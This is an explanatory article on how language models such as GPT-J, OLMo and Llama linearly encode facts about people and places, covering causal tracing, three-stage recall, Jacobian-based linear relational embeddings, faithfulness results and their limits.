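# How language models linearly encode the attributes of named people and places

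## What happens inside a model when it reads a name

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. After training on enough text, it can complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and state that Davis was born in Alton, Illinois, in 1926. The network stores this information in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers fixed by training, rather than in a table of musicians. The information becomes available only when the network processes Davis's name and turns it into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers can read many facts off those vectors with a linear map, one of the simplest operations in mathematics. How far this works and whether the network itself uses what the map recovers are separate questions.

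Researchers usually split a fact into a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). Each attribute of the subject, such as occupation, birthplace or birth year, is the object of a relation.

### From text to probabilities

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models behind much of this research, have about 50,000 of them. A rare name falls into several pieces: that of the sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Each token starts as a vector that depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. A stack of layers then revises the vector, 28 layers in GPT-J and 48 in GPT-2 XL. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. Writing $x_i^{\ell}$ for the activation of token $i$ after layer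 $\ell$, the update is a sum:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel, each with its own weights that determine which positions it copies from and what it copies. The term $m$ comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Each layer adds both terms to the activation, so information accumulates through the layers.

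After the last layer, the decoder head multiplies the activation at the final token by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. This gives every entry a score, and the head rescales the scores into probabilities for the next token. "Trumpet" gets the highest probability when its row has the largest dot product with the final activation.

In these models, a token receives no information from the tokens after it, so researchers usually look at the last token of a name. At "Miles", the name could still turn out to be "Miles Teller". In "Miles Davis", "Davis" is the first position where the model can combine the whole name, and the activation there, at a stated layer, is the subject representation. In "Miles Davis plays the", the model computes that activation without access to "plays the", so it adds any information about trumpets there without a cue that the sentence calls for an instrument.

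### Three stages of recall

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided experimental support for looking at the last token. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and stores every activation. The second adds noise to the subject's starting vectors, which usually spoils the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one stored activation, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of restoring MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

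*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) identifies three successive stages in how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts.

The first step is enrichment, in which early and middle layers add attributes of the entity to its subject representation. To measure this, the researchers applied the decoder head to the subject representation, although no prediction was needed at that position, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then counted how many of these tokens, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers the share was close to half, far higher than at other positions in the prompt. For the American football player Joe Montana, the list included "quarterback" and "NFL". When they deleted the updates from early MLPs in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%, while deleting attention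 updates lowered it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation moves to the final position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation's words lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The effect peaked at lower layers for the relation than for the subject.

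In the last stage, extraction, attention heads at the final position read from the enriched subject representation and write the requested attribute into the final token's activation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one layer's attention update, when decoded alone, had the model's eventual answer as its top token. In the subject representation, the attribute's average rank was only about 1,000. So the activation at "Davis" can encode "trumpet" even when the decoder head ranks that word low, and some further transformation is needed to extract it.

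Both papers studied models that are small by present standards, and Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes much of the outline as the canonical picture, though several details have changed.

The order of events is the best confirmed. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied activations between prompts in four newer models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. For example, the activation at "Japan" in one prompt might replace the activation at "France" in a prompt about the capital of France. In early and middle layers, swapping the activation at the name changed the output to the answer for the new name (here, Tokyo) in 90 to 100% of cases, while swapping the activation at the final token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed. The relation (here,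 "capital of") controlled the final position 10 to 16 layers before the entity did.

Enrichment looks less orderly than it did in 2023. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze an entity's activations at one layer and copied them into every later layer, to find the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. The average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which agrees with early enrichment. But computing an attribute typically took several layers, often with gaps between them, and in over 80% of cases a different set of layers could also compute it. It is unknown whether the model ever uses those alternatives without intervention. The frozen activation was also often not enough by itself, which is a problem for methods that read a name at a single layer. When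 the researchers replaced the entity's activations at all earlier layers with another entity's, Llama no longer answered correctly in 44.5% of cases, because later tokens had also been using information from those layers.

That scatter may explain why the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where causal tracing locates it, a finding Hochman and colleagues cite from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They propose that an edit succeeds wherever it changes a necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there.

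The relative contributions of MLPs and attention also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) found the familiar MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models early attention contributed more at the last subject token. This evidence alone does not establish that early attention stores facts.

A strong early attention effect also appears in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) attributes it to recognising a multi-token name and joining its tokens.

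A model can also represent the same name with different vectors, depending on the words before it. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) covers prompts in which the correct answer depends on a stated year. In four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), the year changed the subject representation and also reached the final token by a separate, direct route.

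### Linear and affine maps

A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix. An affine map also adds a constant vector:

$$f(s) = Ws + b$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subject representation had only two entries, the first tracking a musician's instrument and the second the birthplace. Miles Davis is (3, 1). Louis Armstrong, another trumpeter but from New Orleans, is (3, −2). Cat Stevens, a guitarist, is (−1, 2). Now take

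$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix discards the second entry, so the map sends both Davis and Armstrong to (7, 4). It sends Stevens to (−1, 4). If "trumpet" is at (7, 4) and "guitar" is at (−1, 4), this map implements "plays the instrument". A matrix that kept the second entry and dropped the first would return birthplaces from the same three vectors. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries, though an attribute usually lies along a direction that mixes many of them.

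The images of three points that do not lie on one line determine an affine map of the plane. In a space with several thousand dimensions, an affine map can fit several thousand arbitrary examples exactly, so evidence that a model encodes an attribute linearly has to come from the map's success on subjects that were not used to fit it.

### Where the idea comes from

Treating relations as matrices is an older idea than today's language models. In 1986, Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, and it developed internal units for nationality and generation, though no one had labelled these attributes. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) reports that the network generalised poorly when more than four facts were missing from its training data. The paper's replacement model represented each concept as a vector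 and each relation as a matrix, and learned both together.

The simplest illustration uses the digits 0 to 9, spaced evenly around a circle at 36-degree steps. Adding 3 is then a rotation by 108 degrees, which moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. The system was trained on 70 of the 90 possible sums, found an equivalent arrangement, and completed the other 20 correctly.

Learning could not simply minimise the distance between the product $Ra$ and the correct concept $b$, because shrinking every vector to zero would achieve that. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, instead maximised the probability of the right answer against all the other concepts $v_i$:

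$$\frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert Ra-v_i\rVert^2}}$$

Three-dimensional vectors were enough for the family trees, which contained 112 facts. The system named both aunts of a boy called Colin even when the training data left out every statement of who his aunts were. On a larger, real family tree, most of its errors came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which wrongly counts a man as his own brother.

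Mikolov and colleagues described a simpler, now famous scheme in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). They used static word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur around it. Taking the vector for "King", subtracting "Man" and adding "Woman" gave a vector whose nearest word was "Queen". In this scheme, a relation is a fixed offset, which is an affine map whose matrix leaves the vector unchanged. Adding the same offset cannot take two different subjects to the same point. In the toy example, adding (4, 3) takes Davis to "trumpet" at (7, 4) but takes Armstrong to (7, 1).

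Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) later criticized the standard analogy test in *Analogies minus analogy test*. The test does not distinguish a regular link between each country and its own capital from a general direction from countries to capitals, which even the mismatched pair France and London would share. After separating the two, they still found real regularities in several popular embeddings.

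Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, applied the matrix version to language models, added the constant $b$, and estimated both the matrix and $b$ from the model's derivatives. Paccanaro and Hinton built a system in which relations had to be linear, but a language model is trained only to predict text. If an affine map connects "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" inside it, the model learned that map without being designed to.

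### Decodable, read and used

Research on this subject often conflates three claims about an attribute. The weakest is that the attribute is decodable, meaning that a specified kind of readout can recover it from activations for entities not used to build the readout. For example, birth year is linearly decodable at "Davis" if a linear map fitted on other people recovers 1926 from the activation there. But researchers built that map, so its success doesn't show whether any part of the model recovers the birth year in the same way.

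A stronger claim is that later layers read the direction along which the attribute lies. An attention head multiplies the activation by its own matrix and responds only to what that matrix preserves. The toy matrix above preserves instruments and discards birthplaces. Birth year could in principle be decodable along a direction that every later matrix discards. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found directions that heads do read in Pythia-2.8b, an open model. They combined an attention head's matrix with the decoder head, which let them treat the attention head as a linear readout built into the model. One such head extracted "basketball" from the names of basketball players.

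A model uses an attribute for a given output if changing the encoded attribute changes that output in the way the attribute predicts. A head can read an attribute without the model using it in this sense. In the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", Jordan's sport is decodable, and some heads in Pythia extracted "basketball" and raised its score, but the sport does not supply the answer, which is a country. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the model reaches its answer by adding up several such contributions, some from the subject and some from the relation, and that none of them needs to be sufficient alone.

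A model can also use an attribute that a linear map cannot decode. Hernandez and colleagues found relations that models complete reliably even though no affine map of the kind they tested reproduces the answers. A failed linear readout is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

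## Deriving a linear map from the model's own derivatives

Hernandez and colleagues calculated a linear map from musicians to their instruments using the model's derivatives, which describe how its output responds to small changes in the subject representation. The calculation needs only eight example musicians, whereas fitting a map to labeled data could take a few hundred. The researchers call the map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after Paccanaro and Hinton's scheme.

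### From a prompt to a matrix

The calculation starts with a prompt for one relation, such as "Miles Davis plays the". The model processes it as usual up to some intermediate layer, where the activation at "Davis" is the subject representation $s$. The remaining layers use $s$ and the rest of the prompt to compute the final activation $o$ at "the". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, this remaining computation is a function that takes one vector and returns another:

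$$o = F(s)$$

$F$ contains the attention heads and MLPs of all the later layers, so it is far from linear. Over a short enough distance, though, any smooth function is close to linear, and its derivatives give the slope. For a function between vectors, the derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian $J$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $o$ changes as the $j$-th number in $s$ changes. Near the representation $s_0$ of a known subject,

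$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0)$$

Multiplying this out gives an affine map with matrix $J$ and constant $F(s_0) - Js_0$. The map is exact for Miles Davis, the subject at which the researcher took the derivatives. It isn't guaranteed to work for Cat Stevens, whose representation may be far from $s_0$.

To get a map for the whole relation, Hernandez and colleagues repeated the calculation at eight subjects and averaged the matrices and the constants:

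$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

In each case the prompt also listed the other seven subjects with their answers. Without them, the model might continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "blues". Eight subjects were the most that fit in the memory of a single graphics card, but for most relations the results began to level off after five.

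Averaging gives the right map if $F$ is affine apart from an error whose value and slope both average to zero across subjects. This assumption does not fully hold, because the resulting $W$ is too small.

### Why the matrix needs scaling

Hernandez and colleagues checked the slope by adding up the model's derivatives along a straight line from one subject representation to another. The sum gives the true change in the output, which they compared with the change that $W$ predicts. The true change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes and their sports, and about 4.2 times for countries and their capitals.

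This gap would arise if the function were nearly flat around each real subject and steep between subjects, since $W$ averages slopes only at real subjects. Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalization, which rescales each activation to a standard size before later parts of the model use it. A longer input vector therefore does not lead to a longer output vector, and a map made from derivatives can get the size of a change wrong even when its direction is right.

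Their remedy is to multiply the matrix by a number $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

They judged the result by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model have the same top token. With $\beta = 0$, the map gives the same answer for every subject, but its faithfulness in GPT-J still averaged 0.17 across relations because some answers are common. Average faithfulness rose to 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.59 at $\beta = 2.25$, then fell to 0.52 at $\beta = 5$. They used 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. At that value, faithfulness also agreed most closely with how well they could edit subject representations by inverting the map, which they tested separately.

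A small invented example shows how scaling can change the answer. Suppose the output has two entries, a score for "trumpet" and a score for "guitar". The eight reference subjects average to the zero vector. The anchor, the part of the LRE that is the same for every subject, contributes the scores (1.0, 0.8), so it favours the trumpet. The matrix $W$ is 0.08 times the identity matrix, which shrinks a vector without turning it. The new subject is a guitarist with $s = (-1, 1)$. Then

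$$\beta = 1: \quad (1.0,\ 0.8) + 0.08 \cdot (-1,\ 1) = (0.92,\ 0.88)$$

$$\beta = 2.25: \quad (1.0,\ 0.8) + 0.18 \cdot (-1,\ 1) = (0.82,\ 0.98)$$

The first answer is "trumpet" and the second is "guitar". The subject's own contribution points towards "guitar" in both cases, but at $\beta = 1$ it is too small to outweigh the anchor. The answer switches at $\beta = 1.25$.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a version that scales part of the constant as well:

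$$b_\beta = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i\right]$$

With this constant, the whole map becomes

$$\beta W s + b_\beta = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ magnifies only the difference between the new subject and the reference subjects, whereas in the 2023 formula it magnifies all of $s$, including anything that all the subjects share. The two formulas agree in the example because the reference subjects average to zero. If every subject representation, including the references, had an extra 3 in its first entry and the model's outputs stayed the same, the 2026 formula would still give (0.82, 0.98) and "guitar" at $\beta = 2.25$. The 2023 formula would give (1.12, 0.98) and "trumpet", because it would also magnify the shared 3.

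Papers also differ in how they choose $\beta$. Rohweder and colleagues picked it separately for each relation, from six values between 0.5 and 5. They attribute this procedure to Hernandez and colleagues, who actually chose one value per model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also fits $\beta$ separately for each relation, to avoid putting particular relations at a disadvantage by using the same value for all of them.

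An LRE therefore requires some fitting. The matrix comes from the model, but researchers choose $\beta$ and the layer at which they read each relation's subjects based on how well the resulting maps perform.

### Forty-seven relations

Hernandez and colleagues assembled more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, such as a country's capital. The others cover common sense (the colour of a fruit), word forms (the superlative of an adjective) and stereotypes (the gender that an occupation suggests). The researchers tested each relation in 24 trials, using a different random set of eight examples each time.

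The evaluation used only examples that the model already completed correctly, which for GPT-J were 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples. On these, an LRE that agrees with the model is also correct, at least on the first token. The scores don't cover people whose attributes GPT-J gets wrong.

Almost half of the relations reached a faithfulness above 0.6. The table below lists seven relations about people and countries. The GPT-J scores and the number of facts tested come from Hernandez and colleagues, and are averaged over trials and rounded. The last column gives the scores Rohweder and colleagues obtained for OLMo 3 7B, a more recent open model.

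| Relation | Different answers | Facts tested (GPT-J) | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 24 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 244 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Native language | 30 | 720 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| University attended | 69 | 41 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 238 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| President's birth year | 15 | 11 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
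| Occupation | 31 | 132 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Country capitals are the clearest success in GPT-J. Every country in the set has a different capital, so a map that always gave the same answer would be right for at most one of the 16 test countries. The other scores need more careful interpretation.

The native language relation has 30 possible answers, but in a subset of 100 people, Rohweder and colleagues counted 69 French speakers. If that subset is typical, always answering "French" would do about as well as GPT-J's LRE, which scored 0.65. The problem is worse for the relation between landmarks and continents. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* leaves that relation out because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. GPT-J's LRE scored only 0.56 on it.

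Scoring by the first token is a problem for universities. The names of 29 of the 69 universities begin with "University", so an LRE can be marked correct on any of them without distinguishing one from another. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the result.

The score for birth years is based on very little data. The set contains 19 presidents, and each trial used eight of them as examples. That left 11 for testing, so each one changes the score by about 9 percentage points. The 15 birth years also have only nine different first tokens among them, so a correct first token often doesn't identify the exact year.

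Occupation is a more solid case of moderate success, because its 31 answers all have different first tokens. But GPT-J gave the correct occupation for only about 130 of the 821 people in the set, so the score of 0.49 is based on a small and probably well-known group. In a separate test with three wordings of the prompt, occupation scored between 0.41 and 0.46 and sport between 0.78 and 0.81, so the wording made much less difference than the choice of relation. Some relations scored far lower than any in the table, such as a company's chief executive at 0.06.

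Faithfulness also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, an LRE could recover an athlete's sport from layers 7 to 17, after which faithfulness dropped sharply. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that late layers discard attributes of the name and keep what helps predict the next word. To test this, they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompts, so that the sport was the next word after the name. Faithfulness then kept improving in the later layers.

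They also applied LREs to subject representations from prompts that contained only a name, and the results were similar to those from full prompts. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of enrichment.

### Simpler maps

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four other linear methods to see which parts of it matter. The LRE was the most faithful in all four categories of relation.

The simplest alternative, applying the decoder head directly to the subject representation, did poorly. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that the wanted attribute ranks low in that representation.

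Another alternative averages the difference between output and subject over the eight examples and adds that fixed vector to the subject representation. "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" works the same way. Adding a fixed vector also did worse than the LRE, which indicates that the matrix contributes something a constant shift cannot.

A further test applied the LRE method to the starting vector of the name's last token, before any layer had changed it, and faithfulness was low. The LRE therefore depends on what the early layers add, and the identity of the last token does not explain its success.

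The remaining baseline was an ordinary linear regression from subject representations to final activations, fitted to the same eight examples. It also did worse than the LRE, but it had less information to work with. Each example gives the regression only one pair of vectors, while it gives the LRE a full Jacobian, which describes how the model responds to a change in any direction. The result shows that derivatives make good use of a few examples, but not how well a regression would do with several hundred.

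In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) compared derivatives and labels more closely. They inverted LREs to get one direction for each answer, such as "located in France", and assigned each subject to the direction it matched best. On Llama 2 7B, this method was right for 81% of subjects, compared with 73% for a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) fitted to labelled activations.

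Most of that advantage came from changes to the original method. Chanin and colleagues took derivatives of an activation in an intermediate layer instead of the last one, and averaged over all the tokens of the answer. The averaging also makes it possible to distinguish answers that begin the same way, such as "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights". When they went back to the last layer and the first token, accuracy fell to 74%, about the same as that of the classifier fitted to labels. On GPT-J, the original method reached 78% and the classifier 75%.

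### Dropping the constant

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether $Ws$ alone is enough, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's original scheme. In this version $\beta$ has no effect, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Their data came from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 40 categories of word pairs, including plurals, verb forms and encyclopedic facts such as a person's nationality. On 14 relations between word forms, $Ws$ reached a faithfulness of 90% in GPT-J, compared with 95% for the full affine map with $\beta = 7$. On the other relations, $Ws$ reached 40% and the affine map 61%.

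The two parts of the map appear to have different effects. When Xia and Kalita projected the activations onto a plane, multiplying by $W$ arranged the subjects in roughly the same pattern as the outputs. Adding the constant then moved this pattern most of the way to the outputs. Adding the constant seems less important for plurals, perhaps because a plural is closely related to its singular.

For the colours of things, much of the affine map's accuracy came from the constant. On Llama 7B, $Ws$ gave the model's answer for 19% of the items, adding the constant to the subject representation without the matrix gave it for 45%, and the full affine map gave it for 70%. The relations outside word forms include the encyclopedic ones, so the results favour the affine version for attributes of people and places, although the averages also include relations between ordinary words.

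### Newer models

Hernandez and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B. Relations that were easy for GPT-J tended to be easy for the other two, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71 (1 would mean an identical order).

Faithfulness is similarly uneven across relations in OLMo 3 7B. Rohweder and colleagues tested the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities and report a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for the names of people's fathers. Most scores in the table are higher for OLMo than for GPT-J, some much higher.

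This does not establish that newer models encode attributes more linearly. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation on the same subjects that they then scored, which tends to raise the result. They also counted matches with the model's own top answer, even where that answer differed from the recorded fact. The test set for capitals had only eight countries, because eight of the 24 served as examples in the prompt and another eight as reference subjects. The 87.5% result therefore represents seven matches out of eight.

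A larger test of capitals in the same paper was less favourable. It used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and OLMo named all 22 capitals correctly. With a fixed layer and $\beta = 3$, the LRE produced the right capital for 12. It succeeded on seven of the nine countries from the original dataset but only five of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. Some of its errors were the country's own name, as with Kazakhstan, or a well-known city connected to the country, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco.

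Tokenization can easily distort these scores, as it did for presidents' birth years. The LRE for this relation at first had a faithfulness of 1.000 on OLMo, because OLMo splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the first token of every answer was a space. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the score fell to 0.74. Even then, the token scored in this example is "174", which identifies the decade but not the year. LLaMA 13B splits years into single digits, so every president's birth year begins with the token "1", and Hernandez and colleagues left that relation out for LLaMA.

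### Names and real birthplaces

The "name birthplace" relation has one of the highest scores in the 2023 dataset, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on GPT-J and 0.97 on OLMo, but its label is misleading. It is one of the stereotype relations, with 31 given names and eight possible answers, and it tests which country a given name suggests, as "Giovanni" might suggest Italy. The dataset has no relation for where a particular person was born, so these scores are not evidence that the activation at "Davis" encodes Alton, Illinois.

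Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, did test real birthplaces. They took them from T-REx, a dataset that matches passages of Wikipedia with facts in the Wikidata database. Their method uses labelled examples instead of Jacobians. For each relation they trained an affine map to turn a subject's activations, averaged over all the tokens of the name, towards the row of the decoder head that belongs to the answer's first token. If $D_t$ is that row, training minimised

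$$1 - \cos(Ws + b,\ D_t)$$

where the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers then tested the map on other subjects, and counted a success when the right token ranked first in the entire vocabulary.

At the best layer, the map gave the correct place of birth for 30% of people in Llama 3.2 1B and 35% in Llama 3.1 8B. It was more accurate for citizenship (55% and 57%) and for the languages a person speaks (85% and 86%). Always giving the most common answer would have scored 18% and 14% across all the relations tested. A linear map can thus decode real birthplaces for a substantial minority of people, a share far below the 0.92 that the given names might suggest.

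These percentages are not directly comparable with faithfulness. Ravfogel and colleagues included facts whose correct first token was among the model's top three, so the model itself would sometimes have named a different place. Birthplaces are also usually towns or cities, and many towns will have few or no natives in the training data.

In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to compile attributes of 866 well-known people. For Qwen3 14B, they list country of birth and gender among the easier attributes to decode, and religion and occupation among the harder ones.

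Names may account for part of this. In the same experiment, the researchers also trained maps on the name tokens' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. They scored each map by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a map that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. Averaged over five models and all the attributes of people, maps trained on the starting vectors scored 0.44, and those trained on the best layer scored 0.69. Much of what the maps recovered was therefore available from the pieces of the name alone. Especially for country of birth, the experiment does not separate what the model has stored about a person from what can be guessed from the name.

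## Which attributes a linear map fails to recover

GPT-J can name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but an LRE built from GPT-J's own derivatives almost never produces the same name. In the tests by Hernandez and colleagues, LREs for people's parents and company headquarters also scored far below those for capitals or native languages. The table below shows four relations, along with the number of different first tokens among the answers, which matters for scoring, and the faithfulness that Rohweder and colleagues obtained for OLMo 3 7B.

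| Relation | Different answers | Different first tokens (GPT-J) | Facts GPT-J gets right | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 208 | 90 of 298 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Person's father | 968 | 400 | 206 of 991 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 380 | 183 of 994 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 163 | 316 of 674 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

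The evaluation left out the facts GPT-J got wrong, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain the low scores. The cause could be the number of possible answers, the layer, the method of estimating the map, or the scoring.

### The number of possible answers

Hernandez and colleagues found that LREs fail most often when the answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that these sets of answers may be too large to encode linearly at one layer, so the model uses a more complicated process, possibly spread over several layers.

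The four relations in the table are the only ones in the dataset with more than 100 different answers, which fits this suggestion. Among the other relations, though, the number of answers is a poor predictor of how well LREs do. LREs reached 0.95 for the past tense of verbs, with 76 answers, and 0.69 for the antonyms of adjectives, with 95. They reached only 0.31 for the company that makes a product, with 30 answers, and 0.41 for a star's constellation, with 31.

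Another difficulty is that almost everyone in the dataset has a different father, so the map has to produce a name that none of its eight reference subjects shares. But the same is true of capitals, and the map for those scored 0.88.

Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how large a vector must be to store answers in a linearly readable form. They give each of $N$ possible answers a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each 1 or −1. The dot product of a code with itself is then $6\log_2 N$, and they prove that one can choose the codes so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most $4.5\log_2 N$. Taking the dot product of a stored code with every candidate code therefore always identifies the right answer.

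The vector for a person contains one such code per relation:

$$x = (v_{\text{father}},\ v_{\text{birthplace}},\ v_{\text{occupation}},\ \ldots)$$

A matrix that keeps the first block and discards the others is a linear readout for fathers. The code would need about 60 entries for the 968 fathers in the dataset, and doubling the number of fathers would add only six. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, enough for 68 such codes.

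The relation varies from prompt to prompt, so the model must also select the right block. In the construction, an MLP subtracts at least 2 from every entry in the other blocks, which makes those entries negative, and then sets all negative entries to zero. It does the same to a sign-flipped copy to preserve the −1 entries of the chosen block. This selection is nonlinear, but the readout for any one relation is still a fixed matrix, so a nonlinear model can have an accurate LRE for each relation.

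To see whether training produces anything similar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects with up to 16 relations. Within each relation, they randomly assigned every subject a different answer. The models could memorise all the facts using vectors of 128 entries, too few for 16 separate codes of the length in the proof. Instead, each subject's vector was approximately a sum of overlapping vectors, one for each attribute, known as superposition. A linear map fitted to some of the subjects still recovered the answers for the others almost perfectly.

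A model can therefore encode an attribute linearly even when the attribute has 4,096 answers, each belonging to a single subject, but it doesn't have to. In a control experiment, the researchers fixed the subjects' starting vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the network. With 16 relations, the model now needed at least 512 entries, but it again memorised every fact. A linear map from the subject vectors did no better than chance, because the model had stored the facts in its other weights. GPT-J could store fathers and chief executives in a similar way.

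The experiments also indicate what errors to expect when a vector is too small to store all of a subject's attributes. With 16 relations and only 48 entries per vector, accuracy fell to 59%, and 84% of the errors were other attributes of the same subject. With a real person, this would be like giving their birthplace instead of their father. Ravfogel and colleagues have not yet looked for this pattern in pretrained language models.

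### The layer

Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for each relation by how well they could edit the subject representation there, not by faithfulness. They used GPT-J's layer 6 representation of a company to predict its chief executive, and its layer 8 representation of a person to predict that person's father. Other layers might have worked better, but the LRE predicted chief executives poorly at every layer.

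Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers for each relation in OLMo and chose the one with the highest faithfulness, but the scores were still only 0.07 for fathers and 0.05 for chief executives. A poor choice of layer is therefore unlikely to explain these failures. However, no single layer may be enough, since Hochman and colleagues found that later tokens often use information from a name's representations at several layers.

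The choice of layer does matter for relations that LREs can recover. For athletes' sports, for example, faithfulness fell sharply in GPT-J's late layers unless the sport was the next word after the name. Hernandez and colleagues took this as a sign that late layers discard attributes that don't help predict the next word.

This result may have another explanation. An LRE is computed from derivatives, so it can recover an attribute only if the remaining layers still carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. Agarwal's swapping experiments indicate that by the late layers the final token already holds most of the information needed to predict the sport. The derivatives could then be close to zero even if the activation at the athlete's name still encoded the sport. Removing the relation's words from the prompt avoids this problem, because the model then predicts the sport at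 the name itself.

Maps fitted to labelled examples don't depend on these derivatives, and their accuracy declines much less in late layers. When Ravfogel and colleagues fitted maps to facts from Wikidata, accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through each of three models and dipped slightly at the last layer. The models and relations differ from those in the GPT-J experiment, but the contrast suggests that less information is lost in late layers than LRE results imply.

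Models do seem to lose some information about attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer language model on about 184,000 sentences about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. A linear map recovered 71% of the answers for new subjects from the starting vectors, but only 52% from the vectors after the layer. The researchers attribute the drop to the layer's task at the name, which was to predict the next word. Hernandez and colleagues gave a similar explanation for GPT-J.

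### The method of estimating the map

An LRE uses eight reference subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues used far more data for the maps they trained on pretrained models, fitting each map to 80% of the entities in a category (almost 700 examples for people) and testing it on the rest.

Mean reciprocal rank is 1 when the right token always ranks first. By this measure, the maps scored 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. For people, the right token came first in 58 to 66% of cases, depending on the model.

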